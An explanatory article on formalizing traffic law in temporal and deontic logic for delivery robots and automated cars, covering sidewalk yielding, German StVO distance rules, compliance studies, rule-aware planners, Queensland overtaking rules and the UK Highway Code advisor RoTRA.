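In one clip, a person stopped to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a waiting robot. If a robot with the Wisconsin crossing rule built in reaches a crossing where the walk signal appears only on request, it can't cross lawfully until someone presses the button. If no one does, the robot waits indefinitely, satisfying the formula the whole time.

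The duty to yield to pedestrians has a similar gap. Traffic law mostly uses "yield" for paths that cross, where one party waits and the other goes through. On a narrow sidewalk the two parties may be heading straight at each other. Suppose that parked bicycles leave four feet of clear sidewalk, that the robot is two feet wide, and that a wheelchair user coming the other way needs three feet. An engineer might formalize the duty like this:

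always (*pedestrian-close* → *stopped*)

The robot stops, satisfies the formula and blocks the sidewalk. A better attempt requires it to clear the way:

always (*blocking* → within 10 seconds not *blocking*)

The engineer now has to define *blocking* and decide where the robot should go. It might reverse to the nearest driveway, but it would then be in the way of anyone walking behind it, such as a parent with a stroller. "Yield to pedestrians" gives both the parent and the person being blocked priority over the robot, but does not rank them.

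Pedestrians often step aside before a robot blocks them. When Robertson met a robot on a walk with his family, he told CBS News, "we instinctively got out of its way". If a family has already moved onto the grass, *blocking* never becomes true and a runtime monitor records no violation, even though the pedestrians gave way to a robot that has lower priority on paper. Moe and Andrews note in Issues in Science and Technology that current right-of-way law assumes humans or human-operated machines, and that existing law does not settle how a robot should yield to pedestrians and signal that it is yielding.

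Wheelchair users often cannot move aside for a robot, because the grass may be too soft and the curb too high. Robertson said that people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches had reported problems through his petition. The most common theme in the responses was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Tech Monitor reported that accessibility advocates in Pittsburgh feared Pennsylvania's law would lead to robots blocking wheelchair users on the city's narrow sidewalks, as had happened to a student in 2019. A robot can also cause an obstruction by following a built-in rule. If it waits on a curb ramp for the walk signal, it obeys the signal but may block a wheelchair user's only way out of the road.

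These complaints come from people who chose to report a problem, so they do not show how common it is. The safety and accessibility data that Robertson wants the city to publish would help show that. Other residents describe the robots as considerate. Carlotta Trevino of Lakeview East told CBS News, "They stop for you, they move out of the way". Her experience is compatible with the complaints, because someone on foot can walk around a robot that has stopped.

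A fixed distance would make the duty easier to check. The "shy distance" in the draft ISO 4448 standards covers both walking and standing pedestrians, and on a wide sidewalk the robot's planner could treat it as a hard limit. But if the clear sidewalk is four feet wide and the robot is two feet wide, even a one-foot shy distance leaves only one foot for the pedestrian. The robot would have to stay out of such places whenever someone might come the other way.

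The duty to yield to pedestrians also doesn't cover encounters between robots. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026), the transport consultant Camron Bridgford recalls seeing two delivery robots in Miami block each other until one backed out. If each robot waits for the other to pass, both could be stuck indefinitely. Engineers can decide which goes first with an arbitrary rule, such as giving priority to the robot travelling north, but if the robots belong to different companies, both companies have to adopt the same rule.

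### Sidewalk maps

A robot's planner can enforce a rule against using narrow sidewalks only if it has data on sidewalk widths. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* reports that standardized data exist for road networks, but that sidewalk widths, surfaces, curb cuts and fixed objects vary from block to block and are poorly documented. The article links this gap to the Chicago shelter crashes but offers no evidence that a shelter was missing from either company's map.

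Applying San Francisco's six-foot requirement depends on accurate sidewalk data. The rule concerns effective width, the part that people can use. An eight-foot sidewalk with a three-foot tree pit has only five feet left, so a planner that relies on total width will send the robot where it isn't allowed. Café tables and trash bins can also change the effective width during the day. Even if engineers write the limit correctly, the robot may compare it with the wrong width.

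Positioning errors cause similar problems. Satellite positioning alone can be off by several metres among tall buildings, which is more than the width of many sidewalks. If the law sets different speed limits for the sidewalk and the roadway, a robot that misjudges which side of the curb it is on will apply the wrong limit. The robot's cameras and other sensors can correct many of these errors. Next City reports that cities are also exploring data-sharing arrangements with delivery companies. These arrangements could improve the maps.

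Sensors are less useful for choosing a route, because they cannot measure a sidewalk around the next corner. The robot may be halfway down a block before it detects that the clear width has dropped below six feet. It then has to keep going and violate the limit, stop where it is, or back out past anyone behind it.

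## Translating the German road code into temporal logic

A car on a German motorway is clearly a vehicle, so its engineers know that it must follow the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), Germany's road traffic regulations. But they can't copy the StVO into the car's software, because much of its wording is vague. Over the past decade, researchers in Munich have rewritten parts of it by hand in temporal logic. All their work on motorways includes the duty to keep a distance from the vehicle in front.

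### From the statute to a formula

Under section 4(1) of the StVO, a driver must "as a rule" keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, enough to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes. The provision contains no figure, and Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, who worked with legal scholars in Würzburg on *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), found no fixed value in the legal commentaries either. The distance a driver needs to stop in time after an unexpected emergency stop ahead depends on the road surface, both vehicles' speeds and, for human drivers, reaction time.

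In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this duty into a formula in four steps. First, they collected legal sources: the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws), court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. Second, they restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it before it was written in symbols. Third, they chose the predicates, and fourth, they joined them in a formula.

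In the restated rule, the car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too little space, the car has a set time to restore the distance. The formula is:

G ( *in-same-lane*(ego, o) ∧ *in-front-of*(ego, o) ∧ ¬ O[0, t_c] ( *cut-in*(o, ego) ∧ P ¬ *cut-in*(o, ego) ) ⇒ *keeps-safe-distance*(ego, o) )

Here "ego" is the automated car and "o" is another vehicle within range of its sensors. The software evaluates the formula once for each such vehicle. G means "always", as in the Wisconsin crossing rule, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ separates the premise from the conclusion. The first two predicates limit the rule to vehicles in the same lane whose rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper.

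The rest of the premise allows for cut-ins. P refers to the previous moment, so the inner bracket is true only when a cut-in starts, meaning that the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not a moment ago. O, for "once", makes a statement true if it held at some point in a past interval, here the last t_c seconds. With ¬ in front, the distance rule applies only if that vehicle has not started to cut in within the last t_c seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues set t_c to three seconds. They cite only section 4(1) and the Vienna Convention for this rule, and they list t_c among the values that a user of the formula can choose.

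The predicate *cut-in* is true when another vehicle occupies more than one lane, including the car's own, and both its position and its angle show that it is moving into the car's lane. The formula has no counterpart to the words "as a rule" and applies at every moment apart from the cut-in allowance. Any other lawful reason for driving closer would need its own exception.

### Three distances from one phrase

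The formula leaves *keeps-safe-distance* to a separate calculation. Suppose that both vehicles brake as hard as they can, at a metres per second squared. The leading vehicle, travelling at v_lead, stops after v_lead²/(2a) metres. The car behind first covers v_ego·t metres during its reaction time t, and then needs another v_ego²/(2a) metres to stop. It stops behind the other vehicle if the initial gap is larger than the difference:

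d = v_ego²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a) + v_ego·t

If a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) follows one travelling at 25 (90 km/h), and both brake at 8 m/s², the rear car's braking distance is about 17 metres longer. The reaction time of 0.3 seconds chosen by Maierhofer and colleagues adds 9 metres, for a safe distance of about 26 metres. The one second used by Rizaldi and colleagues adds 30 metres, for a safe distance of about 47. A rule of thumb familiar to German drivers, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54. These three limits interpret the same legal phrase, but a car following at 40 metres complies only with the first.

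Each figure has a reasonable basis. A computer may well react in 0.3 seconds, an attentive person in about one, and a driver can easily halve a speedometer reading. But the choice of figures greatly affects the gap a car must keep. In their tests, Maierhofer and colleagues assumed that the automated car can brake at 10 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 10.5. With both vehicles travelling at 108 km/h, these values permit a gap of only 11 metres, which the driver in front would probably consider tailgating, and a police officer might too.

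The figures also assume good brakes on a dry road. If a slippery road limits both cars in the first illustration to braking at 4 m/s², the safe distance with a one-second reaction rises from 47 to 64 metres. So to follow the rule in the rain, the car has to estimate how well it and the vehicle ahead can brake, which is a grounding problem.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, while an automated vehicle records its surroundings and can measure the gap exactly. This is a good reason to use a number, but it does not determine which one. The wording is also vague because the safe gap depends on the road surface, and better evidence after an accident does not change that.

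The same kind of calculation shows how the cut-in allowance works. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the reaction time is one second, and the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the formula for d gives a required distance of 30 metres. If the automated car then slows gently, at 1 m/s², the gap after three seconds is 19.5 metres. The required distance has fallen to about 16 metres because the automated car is now slower than the one in front, so it has met the deadline without braking sharply.

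If the other car moves in at only 25 metres per second, the automated car has to brake at nearly 3 m/s² to meet the deadline. Section 4(1) also bans braking hard without good reason. Maierhofer and colleagues formalized this ban too, and they treat anything harder than 2 m/s² as abrupt. Their braking rule makes an exception when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, so that the two formulas do not contradict each other.

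### What a theorem prover can establish

The stopping-distance calculation compares only the places where the vehicles come to rest. Suppose a van travelling at 28 m/s can brake at only 5 m/s². The car behind it is travelling at 30 m/s, reacts after one second and brakes at 8 m/s². The van needs about 78 metres to stop and the car about 86, so a gap of 8 metres seems enough. Even with a gap of 10 metres, the car hits the van two seconds after the van starts to brake, while both are still moving.

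Rizaldi and colleagues dealt with such cases in Isabelle, a theorem prover, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. They distinguished five cases by where the car behind would stop, and added conditions on how long each vehicle takes to stop. They then proved that their distance checker is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts a gap exactly when vehicles that brake as assumed will not collide. The checker requires a gap of nearly 13 metres for the van. Maierhofer and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the vehicle in front can always brake harder than the one behind.

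The proof covers the mathematics of the checker, but it cannot establish that section 4(1) means one second or 8 m/s². Isabelle generated the program, but for their example the researchers replaced exact real numbers with the rounded numbers that computers normally use, so the proof did not fully cover the software's arithmetic.

The team used the checker for three rules on overtaking, all from section 5(4) of the StVO. A car that pulls out to the left must not endanger anyone behind it. In court decisions, the driver behind may have to slow down, as long as this can happen safely, so the researchers translated "endanger" as failing to keep a safe distance. On its return to the right, the car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle it has overtaken. It must also return "as soon as possible", which they wrote as:

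G ( *merging* ⇔ *safe-to-return* )

The double arrow means that the two statements must be true at the same moments. The car may not merge before it is safe, and it must merge at the instant it becomes safe. The researchers tested the rules on a single simulated drive, which involved three vehicles and was planned by existing software for automated cars. The drive satisfied the other two rules but broke this one, because the car did not begin its return at the first safe instant. When they weakened the rule to "merge only if it is safe", the drive passed.

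The weaker version omits the duty the statute imposes. A car could stay in the left lane for the next hundred kilometres without breaking this version, because it never merges. Esterle and colleagues relaxed the provision in the same way in their own rules. Rizaldi and colleagues mention a better option, a logic with deadlines, under which the car would have to return within a set time. An engineer would then have to choose the number of seconds, as with the cut-in allowance.

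The two teams also disagree about what overtaking is. For Rizaldi and colleagues, a car overtakes if it changes lane, passes and comes back, and their software discards a lane change that has no return. So a driver who swerves in front of a faster car and then stays on the left hasn't started to overtake, and the rule against endangering the car behind doesn't apply. Esterle and colleagues cite a 1968 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which passing alone counts as overtaking. They require a safe distance to the rear at every lane change, which covers the swerving driver.

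### How often human drivers break the formulas

Researchers can check a finished formula against recorded traffic to see how many drivers would have broken the rule. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the work from motorways to intersections, with rules on stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns, and giving way to traffic from the right. The four sets contain 23 formulas, several of which cover the same duty.

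| Rule set | Rules | Test data | How often drivers broke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues, overtaking | 3 | One simulated drive | No human drivers; the simulated car broke one rule |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, motorways | 9, of which 8 tested on recordings | More than 2,500 vehicles on German highways | Safe distance 37%, speed 22%, unnecessary braking 5%, at least one rule 63% of vehicles |
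| Esterle and colleagues, dual carriageways | 6 | Recorded merging traffic in Germany and China | Safe distance about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China; alternate merging about 1% of vehicles in Germany and over 2% in China |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, intersections | 5 | More than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users | Stop-sign rule about 10% of recorded vehicles; traffic-light rule about 18% of simulated vehicles |

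The safe-distance figures of 37 and 8 percent measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. The 37 percent is the share of vehicles that came too close at any point in a recording of several seconds, and the 8 percent is the share of time spent too close. The studies also assumed different reaction times. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed 0.3 seconds for human drivers, who need longer, so a more realistic value would have put more than 37 percent of vehicles in breach. Esterle and colleagues used one second and found many more violations than an earlier study that had allowed no reaction time.

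Esterle and colleagues found that drivers in the Chinese recording overtook with too small a speed advantage under German law much more often than those in the German one. This is not evidence of lawbreaking, because the drivers in the Chinese recording had no duty to follow German law. The researchers offer three possible explanations: different regulations, different local ideas of a significant advantage, or different traffic. The German threshold is also provisional. The StVO requires a "substantially higher" speed, courts had settled on 10 km/h for trucks, and the researchers applied that figure to cars because they had no other.

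Compliance was 100 percent for three of the motorway rules, which cover stopping, U-turns and reversing, and leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles. This is little evidence of how well drivers obey those rules, since nobody in the recordings stopped or turned around and no traffic jam formed, but it does show that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic. The researchers skipped the ninth rule, on joining from an access ramp, because the recordings contained no ramps.

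The stop-sign figure has the opposite problem. About 90 percent of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the share of violations among drivers who did must have been well above 10 percent. Many rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it. The formula also requires drivers to stand still for three seconds within one metre of the line. The researchers quote a description of the sign that requires only that a driver stop and give way, so a driver who halts for two seconds violates the formula but may still comply with the law.

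A high violation rate can mean that drivers ignore the law, that the formula misstates it, or that someone chose a poor threshold. Esterle and colleagues treated a rate near 100 percent as a probable sign of a mistake in the formula, and used the recordings to correct their predicates. A rate of 37 percent is harder to interpret, because tailgating is common but a definition that no court would accept could produce the same figure. To find out which explanation is right, lawyers would have to judge from individual recordings which drivers had broken the law. Esterle and colleagues left a closer study of false alarms and missed violations, and an expert check of their legal analysis, to future work.

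### What the researchers left out

Motorways were a sensible place to start because they have no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. Esterle and colleagues limited their analysis further by excluding parking, breakdowns, duties after an accident, indicators and lights, most signs and lane markings, and driving with limited visibility. They analysed the rules on lane choice and right of way but did not formalize them. One reason is that, in their legal analysis, the duty to keep right has separate exceptions for dense traffic, built-up areas and roads with three or more lanes.

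The intersection rules also omit pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles, crossings and signals given by police officers. They assume that the car has an unobstructed view, and they deal with only one intersection at a time. The researchers cite a lack of space in the paper and planned to add pedestrians and cyclists later. Space is probably not the whole explanation, because the formulas rely on lanes with a known direction, while a pedestrian can stop, turn around or step off the curb anywhere.

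These omissions matter more than one would expect from the number of missing rules. According to the 2019 German accident statistics cited in the intersection paper, insufficient distance caused 16.1 percent of car accidents, priority mistakes caused 17.6 percent, and another 18.9 percent involved turning, reversing or joining traffic. The formulas are most complete for motorway driving, but the robots in New York, Peccioli and Chicago operated among the people the formulas leave out.

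Even a rule included in the translation can depend on a decision that the code leaves open. For the right-of-way rules, Maierhofer and colleagues had to define what it means to endanger another vehicle at an intersection. In their definition, a car endangers another if, for example, it makes the other brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres, or enters the shared area less than one second before it. In the overtaking rules, "endanger" meant not keeping a safe distance. The two situations may justify different definitions, but a judge can apply the word without choosing between them in advance.

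### Checking a drive and planning one

All these tests checked recorded drives. A recording gives the runtime monitor a single path for each vehicle, including what the vehicle did next. For the safe-distance rule, the monitor computes the gap at each moment and compares it with the required distance. If the gap is too short, the monitor only has to report the violation.

A planner has to create a path among vehicles whose next movements it can only predict. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes the main difficulty. Planners commonly turn each rule into yes-or-no variables, such as whether the car is ahead of or behind a certain truck at a certain moment, and the computation becomes much slower as the variables multiply. With one such choice at each of 15 moments, there are 32,768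 combinations. With five other vehicles, there are about 4 × 10²², although good software rules out most without trying them. The planner must also choose an action when no path satisfies every rule.

Lin and colleagues reduce the work by leaving the ordinary planner in place and repairing its output. A monitor checks the planned path against the formulas. If the path would break one, the software calculates the last moment when the car could leave the path and still comply. It keeps the path up to that moment and replaces the rest. Suppose a plan would bring the car too close to a truck in four seconds, and the car must start braking within two seconds to prevent this. The car keeps the first two seconds of its plan and changes only what follows. Repairing the plan takes less computing than making a new one, and it makes the car's behaviour less erratic for other drivers.

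The researchers tested the method in simulators and on a real car. In one experiment, the real car had to halt before a stop line for the required time. The formulas don't change while the car drives, so they work as static constraints as long as a lawful path remains.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) addresses situations in which the car cannot satisfy every rule. Its planner ranks 12 rules. The physical limits of the car come first, avoiding collisions second, the safe-distance rule fifth, staying in the lane sixth, and arriving on schedule last. The safe-distance rule is the formula of Maierhofer and colleagues, except that the car has two seconds (ten time steps of 0.2 seconds) instead of three to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in.

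To compare two paths, the planner grades how badly each one breaks each rule, on a scale of 32 levels for most rules. It then writes the grades as the digits of a single number, starting with the most important rule, and looks for the path with the lowest number. Just as any number in the 1,000s is lower than any in the 2,000s, no delay can justify a worse grade for distance. But a breach that grows without reaching the next level keeps the same grade, so the planner may accept a slightly shorter gap to arrive on time.

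Halder and colleagues compared this new method with a stricter one on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The stricter method finds the best result for the first rule, treats that result as binding, then moves on to the next rule. It found no path in 51.3 percent of the scenarios. Some of these may still have had a solution, because the method tries a limited number of movements and can run out of candidates after discarding every one that worsens a higher-ranked rule. In the other scenarios, the two methods produced paths of nearly equal quality, but the stricter one took 4.9 seconds on average and the new one took 0.38.

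At 108 km/h a car covers 147 metres in 4.9 seconds and 11 metres in 0.38 seconds. Even the shorter time, measured on a powerful workstation processor, is nearly twice the 0.2-second step at which the simulated car updates its plan. The researchers assumed that other vehicles continue at a constant speed. They have not yet tested the planner on a real car, but intend to.

An earlier highway planner gained much from explicit rules but did not reach full compliance. In *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, Ma and Yu (2023) report that their layered planner raised overall compliance from 13.85 to 84.46 percent and eliminated what they call active violations. Other drivers may have forced the remaining breaches, for example by cutting in. If so, a planner could remove them only by predicting those drivers better, and a formula that makes no allowance for cut-ins would count them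 all as the car's fault.

### Another country or an amended statute

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff say that their rules and predicates are easy to adapt for other countries. This is convincing for the geometry. A vehicle that is *in-front-of* another in Munich would also be in front of it in Madrid, and left-hand traffic mostly requires an engineer to swap the sides.

Right of way is harder to transfer. The intersection formulas rely on a table that gives 16 German traffic signs a priority between 0 and 5. If every road at a junction has a stop sign, all vehicles have equal priority, and the formulas apply the German rule that traffic from the right goes first. At an American four-way stop, the driver who arrives first generally goes first. None of the predicates records the order of arrival, so an engineer would have to add one and decide whether a car counts as arriving when it reaches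 the line or when it stops. The car would also have to store the order while it waits.

The same work can be necessary within one country, as with the American rules for delivery robots. A correct translation also doesn't settle how strictly the car should follow the translated rules, and Mehdipour and colleagues find no consensus on this.

The labour is expensive because it requires expertise in both law and engineering. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) observe that developers of smart automotive technology now need a lawyer's detailed knowledge of traffic legislation as well as advanced engineering skills. They propose a method of breaking down legal text that programmers and the general public can follow. Jian and colleagues want language models to do much of the translation. None of the German teams reports how many hours its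 formulas took, so the cost of translating a second country's road code can only be guessed.

How much work an amendment takes depends on what it changes. If a legislature lowers a speed limit, an engineer replaces one number. If it adds an exception, someone has to rewrite the premise of the rule and check every other rule that could apply in the same situation. Sharing a predicate between rules saves work, but a mistake in it affects every rule that uses it. Maierhofer and colleagues use *keeps-safe-distance* in both their distance rule and their braking rule. If an engineer raises the reaction time from 0.3 seconds to one, the car has to follow at a greater distance, but it is also allowed to brake hard in situations where that was previously a violation. The company then has to repeat the tests for both rules and update every car.

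The law can also change while the statute stays the same. The 10 km/h that Esterle and colleagues require for overtaking comes from a 2009 court ruling. If a higher court chose 15 km/h, their formula would be out of date, and an engineer who monitored only amendments to the StVO would not notice.

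## Exceptions and conflicting rules: Queensland and Britain

Even a correct translation of a traffic rule can leave a car stranded. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, describe a truck that stops to unload furniture in a city lane with a solid line on one side and a sidewalk on the other. As at Gerdes and Thornton's double yellow line, a car that is unconditionally banned from crossing the line has to wait, and behind an abandoned vehicle it would wait for ever. A human driver waits for a while, checks that the opposite lane is empty and goes round. Morignot and Nashashibi believe that nobody would blame the driver, and that a police officer on the scene might even order the driver to go round.

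Their program lets an automated car do the same. It moves the car into the opposite lane if the car has stopped behind a stationary vehicle, the opposite lane is clear and the car's state is labelled "Nervous". The label means only that the waiting time has run out. The researchers did not set a waiting time, which they considered a question for psychologists, and they left other software to switch the label. The program kept the car behind the truck when the label was set to "Relaxed".

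The crossing remains illegal in the program. Its logic can add facts but never withdraw them, so it cannot cancel a record that a move is illegal. Instead, the rule lists "the move is illegal" as one of its conditions and has the car make the move anyway. A companion rule sends the car over the sidewalk on a one-way street. That rule does not require the sidewalk to be clear, so other software would have to keep the car from hitting a pedestrian.

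### Rules that leave no lawful move

Australian law already makes exceptions for some blocked lanes. A driver may cross an unbroken line to get round a fallen tree, a crashed vehicle or a broken-down car, according to *When can you cross unbroken lines*, a guide from the Australian motoring club NRMA. The driver must have a clear view of oncoming traffic, and crossing must be safe, necessary and reasonable. Drivers may not cross to pass a slower vehicle or one stopped in a line of traffic. The furniture truck fits neither list. Even the listed cases are hard for a robot to recognise, because a broken-down car without hazard lights looks much like a car waiting in a queue.

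Without such exceptions, a list of hard limits can contradict itself. Section 191 of the Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* forbids drivers to stop near an obstruction in a position that obstructs traffic, and the section itself contains no exception. Suppose an engineer enters this ban as a hard limit, along with "do not cross a solid line" and "do not drive into an obstacle". If a tree falls across the lane and traffic behind the car prevents it from reversing, the car can only stop, cross the line or hit the tree, and the limits forbid all three. A court would probably excuse a driver who stopped behind the tree, but the planner cannot allow for this unless someone has programmed the exception.

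A single rule can also become impossible to obey. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) uses deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by the company Mobileye. One rule requires a car not to hit anyone from behind. A car cannot obey it if a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of its own. The revised version requires the car not to *deliberately* ensure such a collision. In this logic, a car deliberately ensures an outcome only if the outcome was not already inevitable, so the duty automatically lapses once the crash is certain.

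The revision removes the contradiction but gives the planner no guidance in the last second before impact, because braking hard and not braking at all both comply with it. An engineer needs another rule that makes a slow collision preferable to a fast one.

Another of Mobileye's rules, that right of way "is given, not taken", has the opposite fault. If every car at a junction waits to be given right of way, they all comply with the rule but none moves. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* therefore proposes adding that some car must be given the right of way.

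### Overtaking in Queensland

Legislators often write exceptions into the rule itself with the word "unless". Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, which is designed for this pattern. It combines deontic logic with defeasible rules, which stronger rules can override. They describe the method in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022).

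Under rule 140, a driver must not overtake a vehicle unless the driver has a clear view of any approaching traffic and can safely overtake. The encoding has three lines:

*ban*: always ⇒ forbidden to overtake

*exception*: clear view and can safely overtake ⇒ permitted to overtake

*exception* > *ban*

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule. If a hill hides the oncoming lane, only the ban applies and the car may not overtake. On a straight, empty road both rules apply and reach opposite conclusions. The last line gives the exception priority, so the car may overtake.

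The priority has to be explicit. If two rules contradict each other in ordinary logic, a program can prove anything, including that the car may drive into a wall. In defeasible logic, neither conclusion follows until someone states which rule is stronger. The engineer can tell this from the word "unless", so for rule 140 the order comes from the legislators.

The ban also applies when information is missing. In one simulated manoeuvre, the software prohibited the car from overtaking because it had no information showing that the view of approaching traffic was clear. If the engineers had permitted overtaking by default and treated oncoming traffic as the exception, the software would have let the car pull out despite the missing information.

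Rule 141, on passing to the left of another vehicle (Australians drive on the left), has many more exceptions, covering cyclists, multi-lane roads, vehicles that are stationary, turning right or making a U-turn, and motorcyclists who lawfully ride between or beside lines of traffic. Bhuiyan and colleagues wrote the rule as a ban and seven permissions. If Queensland's government added another exception, an engineer could add one more permission and its priority without rewriting the ban, whereas the German formulas would need a new premise.

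Readers can check each permission because it appears beside the clause it translates. The law lets a driver pass to the left of a stationary vehicle if it is safe to do so. The encoding requires that the driver can safely pass "in a marked lane", a condition that belongs to the exception for multi-lane roads. On a street without lane markings, the encoding would prohibit passing a stopped van on the left even when the law allows it. This looks like a predicate reused by mistake, and correcting it would take one line.

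Some exceptions are harder to apply because legislators wrote them for human drivers. Section 198 lets a driver stop across a driveway for up to two minutes to drop off a passenger, provided that the driver does not leave the vehicle unattended. A vehicle is unattended if the driver is more than three metres from it. With a driverless taxi, it is unclear whose distance to measure. The taxi might never count as unattended, because it has no driver who could walk away, or it might always count as unattended, because it never had a driver.

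### Settling vague terms and testing the result

The phrase "can safely overtake" gives no numerical threshold, so the researchers broke it and similar phrases into questions that a computer can answer. To decide whether a car can safely pass in a marked lane, for example, the software calculates whether the car has a safe distance and whether it can change lanes safely, using formulas from earlier traffic research. The researchers prepared these questions by hand for each predicate (a condition that is either true or false). The five rules that apply to one example manoeuvre needed 38 predicates.

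A driving simulator supplied the positions and speeds of all vehicles every twentieth of a second, so the software did not have to judge from imperfect sensor data whether a rule's conditions were met. The team built eight overtaking scenarios with five manoeuvres each. Two manoeuvres in each scenario were clearly legal or illegal, and three were close to the threshold. For example, if the software required a gap of 10 metres, gaps of 9 and 11 metres were borderline, and gaps of 1 and 20 metres were clear.

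The researchers showed videos of the manoeuvres to 32 licensed drivers, including eight driving instructors. Ten people judged each manoeuvre. On the clear cases, people agreed with the software's verdict 84 percent of the time and with its reason for finding a manoeuvre illegal 86 percent of the time. On the borderline cases, agreement was about 59 percent for both.

Bhuiyan and colleagues take the 59 percent figure as a sign that the borderline cases were borderline, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time. But a badly placed threshold could produce a similar figure. Suppose the software requires a gap of 10 metres and every driver in the study believes 15 are necessary. The drivers would call gaps of 9 and 11 metres illegal, while the software would allow 11, so they would agree with it half the time. They would also agree with it about gaps of 1 and 20 metres, so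 the test would not detect the error. Reporting agreement separately for gaps just above and just below the threshold would reveal it.

The 84 percent figure is better evidence that the encoding captures the main exceptions, although drivers can misremember the law and a video may not show every detail. The researchers acknowledge that in Australia only the courts can settle what the rules mean.

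The software also judges each moment separately. If a car is already alongside a truck when an oncoming vehicle appears, the exception for a clear view no longer applies and the ban returns. The car then violates the rule whether it finishes the manoeuvre or drops back, much as a robot halfway across the road violated the first version of the Wisconsin crossing rule. In *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, Chan, Li and colleagues use a version of the logic that includes time and separates the person responsible for an event from the person who causes it. This distinction matters if, say, the law holds a driver responsible for a passenger's seat belt.

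### The Highway Code as advice

In Britain, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) built RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor), a program that advises the car and leaves the decision to the car's own software. They describe it in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and left out those that do not concern automated cars, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility. They ended up with 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, because some Highway Code rules needed several entries.

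The car sends RoTRA a context (normal driving or an emergency), its beliefs (such as "the light is red"), and its intentions (such as "approach the traffic light"). RoTRA finds every rule whose conditions match and returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should". In the Highway Code, only a "must" is legally binding. A query with 15 beliefs took about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer, fast enough for a car to repeat it continually.

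RoTRA's two labels do not cover the code's permissions. Under Rule 226, drivers *must* use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced and *may* also use fog lights. RoTRA returns "should" for the fog lights, which turns a permission into a recommendation. The Queensland logic has a separate symbol for permissions and could preserve this distinction.

Collenette and colleagues tested the labels on two simulated drivers, both trying to finish as quickly as possible. One followed every recommendation, and the other, which they named "morally bankrupt", followed only the "musts". Both stopped at red lights. The researchers would have failed the "morally bankrupt" car in a driving test because it stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking and cut in front of oncoming traffic when turning right.

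That result shows a gap in the list of "musts". RoTRA can also return the instruction that the car must drive with consideration for others, but the "morally bankrupt" car could not follow it because nobody had defined consideration. The researchers suggest that following the more specific "should" rules can partly substitute for consideration. If so, a developer who builds in only the legally binding rules leaves out much of what gives the vaguest of them, the rule on consideration, its meaning.

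RoTRA does not check whether its recommendations conflict. Collenette and colleagues consider a conflict between a "must" and a "should" easy to resolve, and let the car choose between two "shoulds". They also found that the Highway Code implies an order of authority: people directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. They did not build this order into RoTRA, so a car that detects an officer waving it past a red light would have to apply it itself.

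None of these rules is a static constraint as long as the car is allowed to ignore the advice. A developer could turn the "musts" into static constraints by making the car obey them, and Collenette and colleagues propose proving mathematically that a car's software never ignores a "must". They also suggest placing RoTRA in a runtime monitor. Like the Isabelle proof of the German distance checker, such a proof would not show that the list of rules matches the law or that the car's beliefs are true.

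### An ambulance at a red light

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded the Highway Code's junction rules (170 to 183) in Logical English, a restricted form of English that people can read and a program can translate into Prolog. They then simulated cars, ambulances and pedestrians on three roads with two intersections.

The system considers exceptions after the event. A monitor watching one stretch of road, like a traffic camera, records a "potential violation" whenever a vehicle enters the junction on red without stopping. A separate program, the validator, then checks whether the rules gave that vehicle permission. If they did, as for an ambulance, the violation is labelled "mitigated" and carries no penalty. If they did not, as for an ordinary car, it is labelled "punishable".

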